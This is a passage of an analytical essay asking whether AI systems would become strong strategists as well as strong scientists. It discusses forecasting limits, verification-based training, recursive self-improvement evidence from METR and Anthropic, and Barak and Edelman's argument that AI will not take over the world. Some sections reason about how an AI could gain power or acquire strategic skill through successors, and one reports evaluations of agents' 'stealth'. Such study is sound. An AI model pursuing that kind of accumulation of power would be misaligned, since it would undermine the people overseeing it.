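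Alexander then estimates how good the best possible AI might be, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40–50 and perfect foresight 100. Each estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. To make the scores easier to interpret, he imagines events that a market puts at 50% and that do go on to happen:

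| Size of the assumed improvement | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| From top human to top machine play in chess | 85 | 62% |

These are rough analogies, and Alexander says he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic. The percentages also look less impressive than they are. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave 64% to half of the market's toss-ups and 36% to the other half would average only 54%, but would pick the right side 64% of the time. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

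### How small advantages compound

A small lead in accuracy can produce a large lead in results. Suppose a bettor is right 55% of the time at even odds and stakes 10% of their wealth on each bet. After 1,000 bets, the typical result is 550 wins and 450 losses, which multiplies their wealth by

1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150

The bettor's Brier score is better than that of a market fixed at 50% by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A contest with a hundred questions would almost certainly fail to detect that difference. Whether a forecasting lead is meaningful therefore depends on how people use the forecasts, since a lead too small to measure in a tournament could make one trader far richer than another.

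The size of the stake matters as much as the advantage. A bettor who is equally accurate but stakes 30% each time will typically lose almost everything, because larger losses take longer to recover from. A smaller advantage also pays much less. Someone who is right 51% of the time and stakes 2%, the best stake for that advantage, typically gains about 22% over 1,000 bets.

Compounding also needs a long series of separate bets and someone willing to bet against you. Astral Codex Ten asked the Preseen developer who had turned $35 into nearly $2 million whether he could do it again, which would have taken him past $100 billion. He said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. A government that builds one sea wall is making a single bet, so it can't rely on compounding. A superintelligence that made thousands of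 small decisions in business or diplomacy might benefit a great deal, until it met others as good as itself.

### Acting instead of predicting

People who can't predict an event well can often find out more, prepare for several outcomes or change the event. For example, a government might consider spending $10 million on a sea wall that would prevent $100 million of flood damage. If the chance of a flood is 10%, the wall only breaks even on average. A survey could improve the decision without making anyone more intelligent. Suppose it would show that the chance is really either 2% or 18%, with both equally likely. The government would build only if the chance was 18%, and its average cost, including flood damage, would fall from $10 million to $6 million. The survey is therefore worth up to $4 million.

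Flexible plans make accurate forecasts less important. Suppose a high wall costs $10 million, while a low one costs $6 million and another $5 million to raise later. Starting low is cheaper on average if the chance of having to raise the wall is below 80%. A forecaster who says 20% and one who says 60% would give the same advice, as long as the government can raise the wall in time.

An agent with enough resources can also make the future easier to predict. A company whose only supplier has a 30% chance of failing faces an irreducible error of 0.21 when it forecasts whether it will have supplies. If it adds a second supplier with the same, independent chance of failing, the chance of having no supplies falls to 9% and the irreducible error to about 0.08, even though the company is no better at predicting whether either supplier will fail.

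Strategic foresight includes choosing what to do, so a low limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit it to the same degree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider power, the ability to change one's environment, more important than intelligence. But this also means that the ability to shape events isn't unique to superior minds. A government with mediocre forecasts and a large budget may control its future better than a superintelligence with neither money nor authority.

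### Whether scientific creativity has similar ceilings

Mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind forecasters face. The truth of a precise conjecture doesn't depend on future events, and a mathematician who is unsure about it often lacks only an argument, not evidence. More thinking can then replace a guess with a proof, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. This is one reason to expect machines to gain a larger lead over people in mathematics than in forecasting elections.

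Mathematics has other limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Since "this program never stops" is a mathematical statement, no machine can settle every mathematical question. Even when a statement has a proof, the shortest one may be too long for any physical computer to write down. People have shown no sign of escaping either limit, so neither gives them an advantage over a superintelligence.

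In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that the obstacles to curing diseases, such as slow clinical trials, lie largely outside AI. He also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that mark great human discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. The unit distance disproof was already a strong counterexample, and the Riemann proof in November was another, so this doesn't look like a fixed limit. His point about trials holds up better, because trials provide evidence that nobody has yet.

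A lack of evidence limits judging scientific ideas more than inventing them. If all the available evidence supports a 30% chance that a new drug will work, even the best possible judge can only say 30%. In 1859, a superintelligence might have thought of two explanations for Mercury's orbit, a hidden planet and a new theory of gravity. It would probably still have needed astronomers to look for the planet to be sure which explanation was right.

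## Whether creativity and foresight improve together

A machine might become a brilliant scientist years before it becomes a good strategist, even if nothing prevents it from eventually being both. The usual reason for expecting this is feedback, the information that tells a learning system whether what it did was right. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

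- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts it in terms of practice. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he says that an AI must be able to start the task again, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones. Tasks in science and strategy differ enormously on these points:

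| Task | Wait for a result | Attempts at once | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Seconds to hours | Millions | Whether every step is valid |
| Laboratory hypothesis | Weeks to years | As many as the laboratory has room for | Whether an effect appeared, with some experimental error |
| Three-month forecast | Three months | Thousands | Whether the event happened, but not whether the probability was right |
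| National strategy | A decade or more | One | How things went, but not how they would have gone otherwise |

Luck makes the last row worse than it looks. If one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, someone who sees only successes and failures needs about 385 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take a country about 7,700 years at one trial per decade.

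Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, if tasks that are hard to check rarely become benchmarks, the record contains few cases in which the law could have failed.

The law also predicts faster progress in some sciences than in others. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. The idea is easy to state, but its benefits would take years to establish. A system that learned only from quick feedback would improve quickly in mathematics but slowly in nutrition and national strategy. Slow feedback also limits people, so it removes only the advantage a machine gets from practice.

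### Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that strategy would be a relatively weak field for AI whatever its intelligence. Their essay, from 2022, is about whether AI could seize control of the world. They expect AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields, including parts of scientific discovery. But they imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they see little reason to expect the first to win. They make six claims:

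1. Skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Distant events are so unpredictable that simple rules of thumb do about as well as sophisticated analysis.
2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term tools from a system with long-term goals, and people could then use those tools.
3. Data and computing power may limit performance, in which case an AI couldn't improve without end by rewriting its own code.
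4. When a reward comes only after a long series of actions, the information that a system learns from may shrink exponentially with the length of the series.
5. Developers will therefore train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Such training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if the goal is connected to the short-term objective.

The last two claims are more about an AI's goals than its planning ability. The claim about late rewards strengthens the feedback argument. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that explores at random avoids dead ends for ten actions about 35% of the time, but for a hundred actions only about once in 38,000 attempts. AI agents now complete some tasks that take a skilled person a full day or more, so this obstacle has proved less severe than it looked in 2022.

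For the claim about diminishing returns, Barak and Edelman rely on the limits of prediction and on evidence from human leaders. They cite scores from the tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits, grouped by the men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
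| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

Leaders score below doctors, although the chief executives of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors. Some researchers argue from this that quick processing of information isn't the key to leadership, because leaders would then come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

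Several readers of the essay replied that this pattern could arise even if intelligence helps at every level, because leaders also need other qualities, and people who excel at everything are rare. Some arithmetic supports them. If intelligence correlated at only 0.25 with leadership ability and companies chose the top 0.1% of leaders, those leaders would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for the largest firms.

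On the same assumptions, a machine ten standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would lead better than 99% of people, but worse than a typical chief executive of a large firm. To match one, it would need to be about 13.5 standard deviations above average in intelligence. The Swedish scores therefore can't rule out a large advantage for a superintelligence, though they suggest that the advantage may appear only at very high levels of intelligence. Among chief executives, scores also rise with the size of the firm, the opposite of what one would expect if intelligence mattered less in harder strategic jobs.

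Another objection is that a country's future, unlike the weather, has a lasting trend. A weather forecast for a distant day falls back on the seasonal average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. A policy that raised growth from 2% to 3% a year would leave a country about 63% richer after 50 years, and nobody would have to predict particular events. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends and the rest is noise. This is a good reply about predicting growth but a less convincing one about causing it, because the simple rules that governments have tried often disagree.

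A machine might also reach a strong position without long-range plans, by being better at short contests and winning a little money, information or freedom of action every week. Barak and Edelman would say that people with short-term AI tools could do the same. But people have to specify what they want from such tools, which is hard when the aim is something like "keep us secure". And if a leader accepts the AI's advice on nearly every decision, the company with a human in charge begins to resemble the one run by AI.

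Barak and Edelman count a scientific paper as a short-term product, because others can judge it on its merits. A commenter on their essay objected that science depends on long research programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't clear the approach would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about 20 years later. If choosing a programme like Hamilton's takes foresight, an AI with poor long-term foresight would also be a weaker scientist.

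### Knowledge that people seldom write down

A good strategist knows things that aren't written down in any document, such as which minister will give way under pressure or which department ignores instructions from head office. Language models learn mostly from text, so they start without much of this knowledge.

Ordinary AI tests barely measure the knowledge people gain on the job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are self-contained so as to be fair to both people and machines. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and unwritten know-how. A two-hour task in METR's tests is comparable to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time, so a model that matches the new employee could still be far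 behind the colleague.

A machine could pick up much of this knowledge on the job by reading messages, sitting in on meetings and asking questions. It might even learn faster than people do. A chief executive may know two or three companies from the inside, whereas copies of one AI could work in a thousand and pool what they learned, if the companies allowed it. Knowledge that people keep private is harder to get. For example, a minister who intends to resign may tell a trusted adviser but not an AI.

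Science also has unwritten knowledge. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory had built a working copy of a new type of laser from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Unwritten knowledge, like the feedback argument, is therefore a reason to expect AI to do better in mathematics than in laboratory work or politics.

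### Choosing research projects

One reason to expect the two abilities to improve together is that scientists have to predict which projects will succeed. How much this matters depends on the cost of failure. Suppose 1% of ideas work. If testing an idea costs $10, each success costs $1,000 on average, and doubling the success rate saves $500 per success. If testing an idea costs $10 million, the same improvement saves $500 million per success. Foresight is therefore worth far more in drug design, where tests are expensive, than in mathematics, where they are cheap.

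Models can learn this kind of foresight. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave models pairs of ideas for improving AI systems and asked which would score better on standard benchmarks. Leading models did no better than chance without special training. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper-search tool was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

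Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues reported a similar lead in neuroscience in 2024. Language models could tell a real summary of a study from one with altered results 81% of the time, compared with 63% for experts. This is easier than forecasting an experiment nobody has run, because the wording of a summary can give clues to its results.

Both studies concern results that arrive soon after someone runs the experiment. Nobody has 6,000 examples for training a model to predict whether a whole field will matter in 20 years. Research therefore gives developers a strong reason to improve short-range foresight, but the benefit to long-range strategy is less certain. Even models that already knew a great deal of science needed special training to bring out this foresight, which suggests that the ability doesn't come automatically with knowledge.

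### Practice on past and simulated outcomes

Wei's essay contains a partial answer to the feedback problem. He observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a program. Past outcomes can serve as an answer key for foresight. Wen and colleagues used published results this way, and the Freeciv judge learned from finished games to recognise many scoreboard traps.

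National decisions are harder to learn from, because nobody can see what the alternatives would have led to. There are also few independent cases. The Great Depression hit dozens of countries at once, so it provides much less evidence than dozens of separate depressions would. The outcomes of famous decisions also appear throughout a model's training data.

A simulation like Freeciv can supply the alternatives, but simulated people behave as its designers assumed. If simulated rivals always back down when threatened, a system that practises against them a million times will become very good at making threats, which could be disastrous against a real rival.

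Developers can compare a simulator's predictions with reality over a short period, such as three months, and discard the simulator if the predictions are poor. That would catch some mistakes, but an error too small to notice in three months can grow over ten years. Practice in a simulator would probably help most with decisions that resemble many others, such as setting prices or managing inventory, and least with decisions about a war or a new technology.

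### From one superpower to the rest

Bostrom thought a system with one superpower could use it to acquire the others. A system that excelled at AI research, for example, could design a more intelligent successor, which could then work on the abilities it still lacked, including strategy. The claim that the system could design such a successor and the claim that the successor could acquire those abilities each need separate support.

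AI now seems to speed up AI research. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR also ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. That counts somewhat against Barak and Edelman's suggestion that self-improvement may depend mainly on acquiring more hardware, although a limit could still appear later.

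Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

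There is less evidence that a better successor would also be a better strategist. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tests, so a successor could improve twice as fast on all of them without becoming any better at running a country. Strategic ability would improve along with the test scores if a single ability explains the general factor in those scores, but otherwise someone would have to work on strategy specifically.

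Even if the successor works on strategic foresight, it must find out whether a change to its design made it a better strategist, and that requires the same feedback that was missing before.

But the successor could look for a learning method that gets more from each example, testing candidates where feedback is quick. For instance, it might measure how well it plays an unfamiliar game after only ten attempts with each method. It could then use the best method to study the few strategic decisions available from history. The figure of 385 trials assumes a learner who sees only whether a plan succeeded or failed, and one who can work out why a plan failed learns much more from each case. This looks like the most promising way around the shortage of examples, provided that skill at learning games carries over to politics.

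The successor could also create its own feedback. It could use money earned through its other abilities to run a thousand small businesses, try different strategies in each and see results within a year or two. That would teach it a lot about business, but less about how a nuclear power behaves in a crisis. Bostrom's argument therefore makes it likely that a system strong in AI research would acquire considerable strategic skill, but it doesn't establish how soon this would happen or whether the skill would extend to rare, very large decisions.

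### Tasks that are easy and hard to score

Evaluators have begun to compare the two kinds of work directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

In November METR updated its measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks with checkable answers were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

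Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in a year the best models' evaluation designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

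Results from real work are more uneven than the feedback argument suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without help, agents completed 79% of the company's researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they also completed 69% of communication tasks.

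If only ease of checking mattered, code should have done better than communication, because a computer can test whether code works. The coding tasks may have been harder, or people may accept an adequate message more readily than adequate code. TechRadar also reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, as one would expect from the feedback argument.

### Three ways the gap could develop

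If AI is now better at science than at strategy, its strategic ability could stop improving at some point, leaving a lasting gap. It could also follow the same path as scientific ability after a delay of months or years, or the two could grow at the same rate from different starting points. These outcomes can look alike for a long time. Suppose the length of research task that models can complete doubles in one year, then quadruples every year after that because of some advance. The table gives the lengths in hours, with three possible paths for strategic tasks.

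| Month | Research | Strategy: lasting gap | Strategy: 12-month lag | Strategy: equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 36 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 64 |

A lag and equal growth are identical for the first year and differ only when the pace of research changes. If research speeds up, equal growth means that strategy speeds up at the same time, as it would if both depended on a single ability. With a lag, strategy speeds up a year later, perhaps because developers need that long to find a substitute for the missing feedback. If the gap is lasting, the delay keeps getting longer.

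According to Rodriguez, the test scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. If the same models' scores on strategic tasks also began to rise faster that autumn, that may be evidence that creativity and foresight improve at the same rate. Nobody seems to have published strategic scores over time, and ratings like "borderline above the bar" are too coarse to show a change in speed.

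OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of measure matters, though they compare shorter research tasks with longer ones, not science with strategy. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gap hardly changed in percentage points, from 10 to 11, but the ratio of the two success rates fell from about 1.8 to 1.3. Assuming steady progress between the two dates, success on the longer tasks was a little over three months behind throughout, which fits a lag or equal growth better than a lasting gap.

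The delay between AI matching experts in science and matching them in strategy is probably the best measure of whether creativity and foresight improve together, since percentage scores on a mathematics test and in a business simulation can't be compared directly. Evaluators could record when models first match the median expert on each kind of task and when they match the best expert, then check whether the delay grows. For forecasts a few months ahead, the delay would be short, since AI matched the best forecasters in the same year that it produced its major mathematical proofs. No such dates exist yet for decisions that play out over years.

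The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees signs of a widening gap between tests and real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that the length of real tasks that AI can do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on test results had implied. But he compares real work with projections, which may have been too high. Four months is also too short a period to tell a lasting gap from a lag. In the table, for example, the ability with a 12-month lag goes from half the level of research to a quarter of it in the second year, and then keeps pace.
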